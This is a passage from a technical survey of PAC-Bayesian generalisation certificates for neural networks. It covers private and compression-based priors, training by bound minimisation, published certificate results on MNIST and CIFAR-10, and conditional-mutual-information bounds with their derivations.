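A prior can also use every training example if no single example influences it much. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, make this precise. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. With a prior chosen by such a procedure, the binary-KL bound still holds if we replace the 2 in its logarithm by a 4 and add

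ε²/2 + ε·√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

to K. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this penalty is 0.0001 at ε = 0.01, 0.0056 at ε = 0.1 and 0.51 at ε = 1, so a useful prior needs strong privacy. The part ε²/2 does not shrink as n grows. At ε = 0.1 it can add 0.05 to the slow-rate bound, but only 0.01 to the fast-rate bound with λ = 1, so the fast-rate form benefits more from a private prior.

Such a prior is difficult to obtain for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy used a noisy version of gradient descent that approaches a private distribution only in the long run, and they could not measure how close it had come. On MNIST, one of their networks had a test error of 0.12 and a bound of 0.21. Concentrating the posterior more tightly on good weights lowered the test error to 0.07 but raised the bound to 0.35.

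### Priors that favour compressible networks

The last kind of prior uses no training data and gives more probability to networks with short descriptions. Rounding the weights to a finite set of values makes it possible for the prior to give a single network positive probability. The posterior can then be that one network, and the guarantee applies to a fixed classifier instead of a randomised one. The divergence is ln(1/P(h)) for the chosen network h. If a computer can store h in l bits, a prior that halves the probability for each additional bit gives

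KL ≤ l·ln 2 + 2·ln l.

The second term pays for marking where the description ends.

Lotfi and colleagues compress the network while training it. They fix random initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix M with d columns, and train only d numbers w, setting the full weights to θ₀ + M·w. They round w to a few values, which they learn together with w, and store the result with a code that uses fewer bits for more common values. For MNIST, d was 1,000 with seven values, and the network took up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,110 bits (2,170 nats, or 0.036 nats per training image). They can choose d and the other settings after seeing the data if the description includes the choice, which adds three bits when there are eight options.

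They use Catoni's non-linear bound and minimise over its parameter, so this is a fast-rate bound with tuned constants. They chose it because neural networks reach low training error and because it is tighter when the divergence is large. The table compares their data-free certificates with the best earlier ones. The last column estimates the slow-rate bound for the same networks, using training errors recovered from the compressed sizes and the published certificates.

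| Data set | Compressed size (KB) | Certificate | Best earlier data-free certificate | Slow-rate bound, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 | 11.6% | 21.7% | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 | 32.8% | 46.5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2% | 89.9% | 58% |

The fast-rate form gains more from compression on MNIST, where the certificate is well below 1/4. The two forms do not differ on CIFAR-10, because the certificate there is close to 1/2.

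Pretraining on a different data set improves these results without using up any examples. Pretraining on photographs of house numbers lowers the MNIST certificate to 9.0%, and pretraining on ImageNet lowers the CIFAR-10 certificate to 35.1%. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% for every d. They prove that this is unavoidable, because a short description of a network that fits random labels would also be a short description of the labels, and almost no random labelling has a short description.

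The certificate applies only to the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) criticises later work on language models for the same limitation, since one of those bounds covers a 2-bit version of LLaMA 2 and not the model people use. Lotfi and colleagues also found that their bounds favour small networks, although larger ones usually generalise better. Zhang and Louis tested the 2022 bound, which they call the tightest available, and concluded that both its training-error and complexity terms fail to track how networks behave under small changes to training or data.

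Researchers have since applied the prior mostly to language models. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Lotfi and colleagues that combines random subspaces with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and allows losses other than right-or-wrong error. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the prior in a slow-rate bound for models trained on answers that a program can check. Lamb and colleagues use a shorter code to mark the end of the description. This matters when the description is short, because the 2·ln l term adds 9 nats to 55 for an 80-bit description but only 16 to about 2,160 for the MNIST network above.

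## Training the weight distribution and computing its certificate

Once an analyst has chosen a prior, every posterior comes with a valid certificate, so the obvious way to get a low certificate is to train by minimising the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this PAC-Bayes with Backprop. For a Gaussian posterior it needs only small changes to an ordinary training loop, followed by a separate calculation of the certificate:

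1. Choose the prior means and one standard deviation for all weights, and start the posterior at the prior.
2. Store two trainable numbers per weight: a mean μ, and a number ρ that sets the standard deviation σ = ln(1 + e^ρ).
3. At each step, draw a standard Gaussian number v for every weight and set the weight to w = μ + σ·v.
4. Run a batch of images through the network and compute a bounded version of the cross-entropy loss.
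5. Insert this loss and the KL divergence into the bound, and move μ and ρ down its gradient.
6. After training, estimate the posterior's classification error L̂ from many fresh draws of the weights, and raise the estimate to allow for sampling error.
7. Insert the result and the divergence into the binary-KL bound and invert it.
8. Enlarge the logarithm in K to pay for every prior tried.

With a learnt prior, steps 6 and 7 use only the examples that the prior has not seen.

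### Making a random network trainable

Steps 2 and 3 let gradient descent adjust the mean and spread of a distribution, even though a gradient cannot pass directly through a random draw from it. Writing w as μ + σ·v puts all the randomness into v, whose distribution stays fixed during training, and backpropagation then gives the gradient for w as usual. The gradient for μ equals the gradient for w, and the gradient for ρ is the gradient for w times v/(1 + e^(−ρ)), each plus a term from the divergence. One backward pass gives both gradients, although there are twice as many numbers to train. Training ρ instead of σ keeps the standard deviations from becoming negative.

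Step 4 needs a substitute for classification error because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a predicted label, so the error's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class, has a useful gradient, but it needs clipping and rescaling to fit the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues raise any probability below 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵, which caps the loss at 11.5, and then divide by 11.5. They found that a floor above 10⁻² distorted the loss.

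After the division, the loss can be much smaller than the classification error. A network that assigns probability 0.1 to each of ten digits has a rescaled loss of 0.20 and a classification error of 0.90. A low bound on the rescaled loss therefore guarantees little about errors, so step 6 measures the classification error separately. The difference in scale also distorts training, because the objective balances the divergence against a loss several times smaller than the classification error in the certificate.

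### From weight draws to a certificate

The divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula, but L̂ is an average over infinitely many networks, so step 6 can only sample it. If the analyst simply used the sample average, a lucky set of draws would make the certificate too low, and its stated confidence would be wrong. Langford and Caruana's remedy treats the draws as a second set of independent trials. If m draws have an average training error of L̂_m, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws

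kl(L̂_m‖L̂) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/m.

Inverting this gives an upper limit on L̂, which replaces L̂ in the binary-KL bound. The bound increases with L̂, so the final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

Dziugaite and Roy used 150,000 draws with δ′ = 0.01 in 2017, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the same values. At a measured error of 2%, the correction adds 0.0012 with 150,000 draws. With 1,000 draws it would add 0.018, more than twice the gap between training error and certificate in the best fully connected network below. Classifying all 60,000 MNIST images with each of the 150,000 draws takes nine billion classifications. This is feasible for small networks. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, by García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, reports a few minutes per run on one type of consumer graphics card.

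Step 8 accounts for a search that makes the prior depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy allowed any prior variance of the form 0.1·e^(−j/100), with j a positive whole number, and assigned the j-th value a fraction 6/(π²j²) of δ. Neighbouring values differ by only 1%, so they could treat the variance as continuous during training and round it to an allowed value afterwards. At their starting variance, e⁻⁶, the union bound adds about 12 nats to a divergence of more than 5,000.

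Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues searched over seven prior widths and, for learnt priors, up to 30 combinations of dropout rate, learning rate and momentum. A union bound over the resulting priors, at most 210, adds up to ln 210 ≈ 5.3 nats to the complexity term. Their published certificates omit this correction, which would raise their best fully connected certificate by about 0.0006.

Settings that affect only the posterior, such as its learning rate, need no such correction. However, the lowest of many Monte Carlo estimates is probably low partly because of lucky draws. Repeating the estimate for the selected network with fresh draws solves this.

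The certificate can also replace a validation set in such a search. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 convolutional networks with different settings on a tenth of the MNIST training data, and the networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors.

### The first non-vacuous certificates for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy used an early version of this procedure in their 2017 experiments. They trained each network in the ordinary way for 20 epochs on their two-class version of MNIST, which left almost no training errors. They then centred the posterior on the trained weights and ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the slow-rate bound, adjusting the means, the spreads and the prior variance together. The prior stayed centred on the random initial weights. They computed the certificates by inverting the binary-KL bound, and the certificates hold with probability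 at least 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Divergence (nats) | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,601 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 1,200 | 943,201 | 5,977 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 300, 300 | 326,101 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,201 | 6,534 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,401 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
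| 600, 600, 600 | 1,192,801 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 471,601 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

The errors are those of the randomised network. Every certificate on true labels is well below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, but five to seven times the test error. The certificates grow slowly with network size. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of weights rises sevenfold, while the divergence rises by less than 50%.

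Inversion makes the bound much tighter. For the first network, it gives 0.161, compared with 0.245 from the slow-rate bound used as the training objective, at the same training error and divergence.

For random labels, Dziugaite and Roy reported only the square-root term of the slow-rate bound, because the inverted bound cannot exceed 1. Ideally, minimising the bound on random labels would return the posterior to the prior, with a training error near 50% and almost no divergence. In practice, the training error rose only to 11%.

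On true labels, optimizing the bound hardly moved the weights. The original trained weights were closer to the centre of the learned Gaussian than any of 10,000 random draws from it. The certificate therefore applies to a distribution centred near the solution that ordinary training found, but not to that solution itself.

*PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), by Rivasplata and colleagues, reported similar test errors on the two-class task but much lower certificates. Lotfi and colleagues list the best of them as 2.2%. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce a result of that kind (see the previous section).

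### Slow-rate and fast-rate training objectives

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then compared three objectives on the ten-class task under the same conditions: the slow-rate bound, the fast-rate λ bound and the quadratic bound. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units and a convolutional network with four layers. The learnt priors came from ordinary training with dropout, using half of the images. They computed every certificate by inverting the binary-KL bound, so differences between the rows come from the posteriors that each objective produced.

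| Network and prior | Objective | Divergence per example | Training error | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, data-free | Quadratic | 0.1383 | 0.0951 | 0.3155 | 0.0921 |
| | λ | 0.1856 | 0.0742 | 0.3275 | 0.0732 |
| | Slow-rate | 0.0810 | 0.1531 | 0.3304 | 0.1411 |
| Fully connected, learnt | Quadratic | 0.0010 | 0.0204 | 0.0279 | 0.0202 |
| | λ | 0.0054 | 0.0178 | 0.0354 | 0.0196 |
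| | Slow-rate | 0.0001 | 0.0247 | 0.0284 | 0.0230 |
| Convolutional, data-free | Quadratic | 0.1039 | 0.0535 | 0.2165 | 0.0513 |
| | λ | 0.1256 | 0.0430 | 0.2202 | 0.0397 |
| | Slow-rate | 0.0622 | 0.0932 | 0.2277 | 0.0869 |
| Convolutional, learnt | Quadratic | 0.0001 | 0.0127 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |
| | λ | 0.0010 | 0.0123 | 0.0186 | 0.0106 |
| | Slow-rate | 0.0000 | 0.0139 | 0.0166 | 0.0123 |

The quadratic objective has the lowest certificate in all four groups, but the choice of prior affects the certificate far more than the choice of objective. Learning the prior lowers the fully connected network's certificate by about 0.29, while the three objectives differ by 0.015 with a data-free prior and 0.0075 with a learnt one. With a data-free prior, the convolutional network's certificate is about 0.10 lower than the fully connected network's. Ordinary training on all the images gave test errors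 of 0.0152 and 0.0092, so the certified networks lose little accuracy with learnt priors but a lot with data-free ones.

A single fixed network with the posterior mean as its weights often has lower test error than the randomised network. In the first row, its error is 0.0558, compared with 0.0921 for the randomised network. The certificate covers only the randomised network.

The objectives behave differently because their gradients give K different weights relative to the training loss. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training loss and of K, and only the ratio of the two weights affects where training settles. The weight on K relative to the loss is 1/√(8K) for the slow-rate bound and 1/λ for the λ bound. With the fully connected network and learnt prior, the quadratic objective reached a rescaled cross-entropy of 0.0092 and K of about 0.0013. At these values, the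 relative weight is 9.8 for the slow-rate objective, 2.4 for the quadratic one and 1 for the λ objective at λ = 1. The divergences in the table follow this order, and the objective with the heaviest penalty stayed closest to the prior.

The λ results also suggest a problem with how λ was trained. When λ is at its best value, the λ and quadratic objectives are the same function and should lead to the same network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues started λ at 1 and adjusted it by gradient descent, alternating with the weights. In the learnt fully connected case, the resulting divergence was five times that of the quadratic objective, probably because λ stayed too close to 1. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this in their fast-rate training by using a formula to set the parameter to approximately its best value at every step.

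A heavy penalty on the divergence can help when the prior is already good. On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a 15-layer network with a prior learnt on 70% of the data. The certificate was 0.1667 with the slow-rate objective, 0.1806 with the quadratic and 0.2121 with the λ objective. The slow-rate objective seems to have given the lowest certificate because it kept the weight distribution closest to the prior, with a divergence about a ninth of the quadratic objective's. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead credit its advantage above a loss of 1/4, but these certificates are all below 1/4. The slow-rate objective's test error was slightly higher than the quadratic objective's, at 0.1475 compared with 0.1463.

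Practitioners often multiply the divergence by a small factor in the objective but leave it unscaled in the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this the KL-attenuating trick. With the quadratic objective, a factor of 0.001 (the paper's text gives 0.0001) lowered the test error of the convolutional network with a data-free prior from 0.0513 to 0.0305, but raised the certificate from 0.2165 to 0.2824.

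### Gradients through the inversion

Every objective so far is a relaxation of the binary-KL bound. An analyst can also train on the inverted bound itself, using the derivative from the section on choosing a bound. García-Pérez and colleagues credit the idea to a 2009 paper by Germain and colleagues. Others used it between that paper and theirs, although García-Pérez and colleagues suggest that more recent work had overlooked it. *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018), by Reeb and colleagues, gives the derivatives and trains with them. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) and *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) both take the derivatives from that 2018 paper.

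When K is large, the inverted bound is almost 1 and hardly responds to changes in the weights, which gave Dziugaite and Roy a reason to avoid it in 2017. With a training loss of 0.5 and K = 3, for example, the inverted bound's slope in K is 0.0012, compared with 0.20 for the slow-rate bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes the same difficulty. It matters most for a posterior that starts far from its prior, as Dziugaite and Roy's did, because a posterior that starts at the prior begins with a small K.

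García-Pérez and colleagues compared the quadratic bound, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound from the section on choosing a bound, and the inverted binary-KL bound as objectives in three ways on MNIST, using the same fully connected architecture as above and a data-free prior. The table gives certificates for classification error, with a spread of two standard deviations over ten random seeds where the paper reports it.

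| Objective | Plain | Corrected for classification error | Corrected, with tuned KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.345 ± 0.021 | 0.315 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.335 | 0.329 ± 0.005 | 0.315 |
| Inverted binary-KL | 0.356 | 0.325 ± 0.006 | 0.315 |

In the plain version, the inverted bound gave the best certificate for the rescaled cross-entropy, 0.165, but not for classification error. The mismatch of scales again explains this. The network trained with the quadratic objective had a rescaled cross-entropy of 0.082, a classification error of 0.301 and a divergence of 0.033 per example. For this network, the objective weighs K 1.7 times as heavily as the cross-entropy. If the classification error moves in proportion to the cross-entropy, the right weight for the final certificate is about 0.5, so training held the posterior too close to the prior. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin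 objective did best on classification error because it puts too little weight on the divergence, which partly cancels the mismatch.

The correction relies on the observation that, over a training run, the classification error was roughly proportional to the rescaled cross-entropy, with a factor of about 3.5. García-Pérez and colleagues estimate this factor from running averages of the two losses, multiply the cross-entropy's gradient by it, and calculate the weight on the divergence from the classification error. The correction improves all three certificates. The difference between 0.325 and 0.329 is smaller than the spread across seeds, so only the quadratic objective is clearly worse than the other two.

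The last column adds a search over a factor that multiplies the divergence in the objective. García-Pérez and colleagues show that such a search can make the objectives equivalent because, at any good solution, the gradients of two objectives are weighted sums of the same two gradients. Scaling the divergence by a single factor can therefore align the two objectives' gradients. They found that the best factor can be above 1, and call the method KL modulating instead of attenuating. The factor affects only the posterior, so trying many values takes computing time but does not loosen the bound.

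The choice between a slow-rate and a fast-rate objective therefore matters much less than the earlier comparisons suggest, at least on this task. The objectives differ in how much weight they give divergence relative to loss, and an analyst can tune that weight. The improvement from 0.325 to 0.315 for the inverted bound also means that the proportional correction is imperfect, since the extra factor would not help if the gradient were exact.

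None of this lowered the best known certificate for the architecture. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published a certificate of 0.3155 four years earlier, using the plain quadratic objective that gives 0.425 in the table above. García-Pérez and colleagues do not explain the difference. The earlier network has a divergence per example of 0.138, compared with 0.107 to 0.117 for the tuned ones, although an objective that overweights the divergence should make it smaller. The two implementations may have weighted the divergence differently.

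Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, apply gradient descent to the classification error itself instead of a substitute loss. If the last layer's weights are independent Gaussians, then the network's outputs are Gaussian for any fixed values in the last hidden layer. The probability of a wrong answer is then a smooth function of the outputs' means and variances. With two classes, this probability has a formula in terms of the normal distribution; with more classes, sampling gives unbiased estimates of the probability and its gradient. They report tighter certificates than the standard training methods of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in all their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both data-free and learnt priors.

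### The CIFAR-10 claim

García-Pérez and colleagues also present their CIFAR-10 results as the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for neural networks on that data set, a claim that is defensible only for Gaussian posteriors over all of a network's weights with data-free priors. For that case, Lotfi and colleagues list the earlier result as 90%, which is no better than random guessing. The best certificate from García-Pérez and colleagues is 73.8%, for a convolutional network with 9,946 weights. Lotfi and colleagues had published a certificate of 58.2% in 2022, also with a data-free prior, by compressing the network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reached 16.7% with a learnt prior, an approach that García-Pérez and colleagues exclude because they regard it as equivalent to a train–test split.

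Compression also came first at larger scale. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), by Zhou and colleagues, certified a compressed network on ImageNet. But Lotfi and colleagues list its error certificate as 96.5% and the same method's result on CIFAR-10 as vacuous.

The inverted objective had a practical advantage in the CIFAR-10 experiments. On a five-layer network with 12,266 weights, it gave a certificate of 0.756, while the quadratic and refined Tolstikhin–Seldin objectives left the posterior equal to the prior and gave certificates above 0.9. On larger networks, the posterior stayed equal to the prior with all three objectives. García-Pérez and colleagues did not tune the factor multiplying the divergence in these experiments, so a different factor might have let the quadratic and Tolstikhin–Seldin objectives move the posterior away from the prior.

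### The cost of independent Gaussian weights

Step 2 restricts the posterior to distributions in which every weight varies independently, so a better objective can only find the best posterior of that kind. In *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, Pitas (2019) kept the posterior mean at the trained weights and found on MNIST that learning a separate spread for every weight gave almost no improvement over one common spread. Most of the improvement came from centring the prior on the initial weights instead of zero, which turned vacuous bounds into non-vacuous ones. An approximation that allows some weights to vary together improved the bounds for networks with low to medium training error.

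Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, compared the Gaussian with the best possible posterior to measure how much the Gaussian loosens the certificate. For the λ bound with fixed λ, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior from the section on the fast-rate bound, with λ in place of c. They set λ to 1 and sampled from this posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over the loss surface and records its positions. Its divergence from the prior has no formula, so they estimated it by sampling from a series of distributions between the prior and the posterior, averaging the loss at each stage, and integrating the averages. The integrand is decreasing and convex, so the trapezium rule overestimates the integral, which makes the certificate looser rather than too low.

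| Data | Gaussian posterior | Gibbs posterior | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit, 30,000 images | 0.160 | 0.134 | 2.6 |
| Odd or even digit, 60,000 images | 0.164 | 0.108 | 5.6 |
| Ten digits at 14 × 14 pixels, 30,000 images | 0.245 | 0.189 | 5.6 |
| Ten digits at 14 × 14 pixels, 60,000 images | 0.238 | 0.186 | 5.2 |
| Ten digits at full size, 30,000 images | 0.230 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
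| Ten digits at full size, 60,000 images | 0.207 | 0.176 | 3.1 |

These are small networks with data-free priors, and the figures come from the binary-KL bound. The two-class task differs from Dziugaite and Roy's, so the certificates are not comparable with theirs. For odd and even digits with all the images, the Gibbs posterior has almost twice the Gaussian's divergence (0.0195 per example against 0.0105) but less than half its training error (0.040 against 0.096). Without the allowance for sampling error, the binary-KL bound at these values is 0.092 for the Gibbs posterior and 0.145 for the Gaussian, so the gap between their certificates is not a side effect of the different sampling methods.

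The Gibbs figures are estimates, not certificates, because the allowance for sampling error assumes independent draws, but successive positions of the particle are dependent, and nobody can fully verify that such a simulation has reached its target distribution. Ujváry and colleagues thinned the samples to reduce the dependence and ran standard convergence checks. They also computed a more cautious estimate, which assumes only that the samples' distribution is not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is. Under that assumption, the gap on full-size MNIST with all the images falls from 3.1 to 1.9 points, and the gap for odd and even digits falls from 5.6 to 4.6.

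Permuting the hidden units of a network changes its weights but not its predictions, so part of the divergence between posterior and prior comes from concentrating the posterior on one of many equivalent arrangements. Dziugaite and Roy note that spreading the posterior over all of them can lower the divergence and never raises it, provided the prior treats them alike. For a layer of 600 units, which has 600! arrangements, the reduction is at most ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats. Their own prior does not treat the arrangements alike because it is centred on one particular random initialisation, but they found that this gave much better bounds than a prior centred at zero.

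## Bounds for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent

Most people train networks by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with no divergence term in the objective. An analyst can still certify such a network by placing a Gaussian around its final weights and measuring the Gaussian's divergence from a prior. Since training does not keep the weights near the prior, the analyst has to predict where they will end up when choosing it. Hellström and Durisi build such a prior in the setting of *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020), where the prior may depend on all the available images but not on which of them were used for training.

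### The random-subset setting

The analyst arranges 2n examples into n pairs and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide which of its two examples to train on. The other n examples stay unused.

With four images, the pairs might be (A, B) and (C, D). The two coins then select one of four training sets: A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. The prior may depend on all four images but not on the coins. The best such prior on average is the mean of the four posteriors that training would produce.

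Suppose training is deterministic and produces a different network from each of the four sets. This prior gives each network probability 1/4, so the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If only the first coin affects the result, there are two possible networks and the divergence is ln 2. If the data don't affect the result, the divergence is zero.

The divergence is at most ln 4, because each posterior makes up a quarter of the prior. With n pairs, each posterior makes up at least 2⁻ⁿ of the averaged prior, so the divergence is at most n·ln 2, or one bit per pair.

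Averaged over images and coins, this divergence is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the trained weights reveal about the coins to someone who already has all 2n examples. Ordinary mutual information, which appeared with the oracle prior, measures what they reveal about the training set itself and can be infinite. For example, a classifier might label a number 1 if it lies above a cut-off, and training might set the cut-off to the largest training example labelled 0. If the numbers are continuous, the cut-off reveals an infinite amount of information because it reproduces one of them exactly. In the random-subset setting, it only identifies one of 2n known numbers, which reveals at most about ln(2n) nats, or 11 nats for n = 30,000.

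*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) cites a proof by Livni and Moran that ordinary PAC-Bayesian bounds must stay trivial for some families of classifiers with finite VC dimension d. If the prior can instead depend on the unordered pairs, a suitable training procedure has a divergence of at most d·ln(2n). This bound does not help with large networks, whose VC dimension usually exceeds the number of examples.

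The divergence is guaranteed to be at most n·ln 2 only for the averaged prior, and computing that prior takes 2ⁿ training runs, which is infeasible for n = 30,000. Hellström and Durisi approximate it by training ten networks on different subsets of the 2n images and centring a Gaussian on the mean of their final weights. The divergence from this approximate prior can exceed n·ln 2. The methods of the previous section minimise the bound directly, but Hellström and Durisi do not consider this feasible in this setting.

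### Why the bound concerns the unused examples

The earlier proofs fixed the prior and averaged over the draw of the examples, which brought in the population loss. Here the prior depends on the examples, so the proof holds all 2n of them fixed and averages only over the coin flips, which decide which example of each pair counts towards the training loss and which towards the test loss. The proof can therefore compare the training and test losses, but it cannot bound the population loss.

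Averaging over the images as well removes the difference, because the average test loss equals the average population loss. Steinke and Zakynthinou's bounds are of this kind. With CMI for the conditional mutual information and every loss averaged over images, coins and training, they are

slow-rate: L ≤ L̂ + √(2·CMI/n)

fast-rate: L ≤ 2·L̂ + 3·CMI/n.

These bounds do not require collecting the unused examples, which exist only in the analysis, but they give little information about a particular training run. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a procedure that overfits completely with a small probability p and otherwise outputs a fixed classifier. Its conditional mutual information is only about p·n bits, so the average bound can be low even though a fraction p of runs are useless. Hellström and Durisi's bounds use the divergence of the actual run and hold with high probability.

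To turn their bounds into guarantees on the population loss, Hellström and Durisi replace δ by δ/2 and add

√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

which is 0.0085 for n = 30,000 and δ = 0.05. This allows for the difference between the loss on n unused examples and the loss on new ones. It shrinks as 1/√n, so even the fast-rate bound has a slow-rate part once it covers the population loss. The analyst has the unused images and could also measure the test loss on them directly. The bound is therefore mainly useful for testing whether the theory accounts for a network's accuracy.

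### The two derivations

For a fixed network and a fixed set of 2n examples, let a and b be the network's losses on the two examples in one pair. The coin flip determines which is the training loss and which is the test loss, with equal probability.

For the slow-rate bound, look at the test loss minus the training loss. For this pair it is a − b or b − a, so it has mean zero and lies between −1 and 1. Its variance proxy is at most 1, and the average over n pairs has a proxy of 1/n. In the ordinary slow-rate proof the proxy was 1/(4n). Part of the increase is unavoidable, because two losses now fluctuate instead of one. The rest comes from allowing for the worst case, where the network gets exactly one image right in every pair. The same Gaussian argument as before gives

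average over the coins of exp( ((n − 1)/2)·(test loss − L̂)² ) ≤ √n.

For the fast-rate bound, multiply the training loss by a constant γ > 1 and choose λ > 0. For one pair, the quantity to control is the average of

exp(λ·(a − γb)) and exp(λ·(b − γa)).

Hellström and Durisi use the inequality e^y ≤ 1 + y + (c/λ²)·y² for y ≤ λ, where c = e^λ − 1 − λ. Since the losses lie between 0 and 1, a² ≤ a and b² ≤ b, and the average is at most

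1 + ((a + b)/2)·( λ(1 − γ) + c·(1 + γ²) ).

(They omit the factor (a + b)/2, which does not affect the conclusion.) The average is therefore at most 1 whenever

λ(1 − γ) + (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + γ²) ≤ 0.

The coins are independent, so multiplying over the n pairs gives

average over the coins of exp( λn·(test loss − γ·L̂) ) ≤ 1.

From here both proofs follow the earlier ones: average over the prior, change the measure and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ over the images and the coins,

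slow-rate: test loss ≤ L̂ + √( (2/(n − 1))·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(√n/δ)) )

fast-rate: test loss ≤ γ·L̂ + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

Hellström and Durisi set γ = 1.795 and λ = 1/2.98, which makes the fast-rate bound

test loss ≤ 1.795·L̂ + 2.98·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n.

Both constants are smaller than Steinke and Zakynthinou's 2 and 3, which also satisfy the condition but leave some slack.

With n = 30,000, δ = 0.05, a training loss of 0.02 and a divergence of 300 nats, the slow-rate random-subset bound is 0.163, compared with 0.092 for the ordinary slow-rate bound. The fast-rate random-subset bound is 0.066, compared with 0.048 for the ordinary fast-rate bound with c = 1. The random-subset bounds are looser at equal divergence, so they help only if the prior lowers the divergence enough to compensate.

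### Better constants

The condition linking λ and γ is stricter than it needs to be. The average of the two exponentials is a convex function of a and b, so its largest value occurs where each loss is 0 or 1. If both are 0, the average is 1, and if both are 1, it is below 1 for any γ above 1. The only case left is one right and one wrong answer, which gives the exact condition

e^λ + e^(−γλ) ≤ 2.

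The table compares the resulting multipliers on the divergence per example with those from Hellström and Durisi's condition and from Catoni's linear bound in the ordinary setting.

| Factor on the training loss | Hellström and Durisi's condition | Exact condition | Catoni, ordinary setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.795 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
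| 2.41 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Under Hellström and Durisi's condition, the multiplier has a minimum of 2.74, at γ = 2.41. Under the exact condition, it keeps falling as γ grows. The multipliers are still well above Catoni's.

### Zero training loss

If the network makes no training errors, γ·L̂ is zero however large γ is. As γ goes to infinity, the exact condition becomes e^λ ≤ 2, so λ can be ln 2 and the bound is

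test loss ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(n·ln 2).

The multiplier is now 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. It cannot be lower in the average version, because a procedure that reveals every coin has a conditional mutual information of n·ln 2 and can have a test loss of 1.

Hellström and Durisi prove this bound only for the averaged prior, which nobody can compute. Their proof uses the fact that some choice of coins would have produced any network drawn from that prior, so the network has zero loss on at least one image of every pair. The argument above does not require this property, because a pair on which the network has two positive losses contributes nothing in the limit as γ goes to infinity. The bound therefore holds for any prior that does not depend on the coins.

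The averaged prior is still hard to avoid in practice. The bound requires zero training loss for every network the posterior can produce, and a Gaussian posterior will occasionally produce one that makes mistakes. Removing the noise leaves a single network, whose divergence from any Gaussian prior is infinite. For the bound to be finite, the prior must give positive probability to those exact weights, and the averaged prior is the natural choice.

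Even with that prior, the bound may be vacuous. If every choice of coins leads to different weights, as is likely for gradient descent without noise, the divergence is exactly n·ln 2 and the bound is slightly above 1. Compressed networks are an exception, since computing their prior over short descriptions requires no training runs.

### Certifying one sampled network

Like Catoni's bound, both bounds have single-draw versions, which cover one set of weights w drawn from the posterior and then kept:

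slow-rate: test loss ≤ L̂(w) + √( (2/(n − 1))·(ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(√n/δ)) )

fast-rate: test loss ≤ γ·L̂(w) + (ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

The proofs apply Markov's inequality to the exponential for the sampled weights, without first averaging over the posterior. The probability 1 − δ then covers the draw of the weights too, as in Catoni's version.

One can train a network by gradient descent, add Gaussian noise to the final weights once, and bound the risk of the resulting network. The bound does not apply to the weights before the noise was added.

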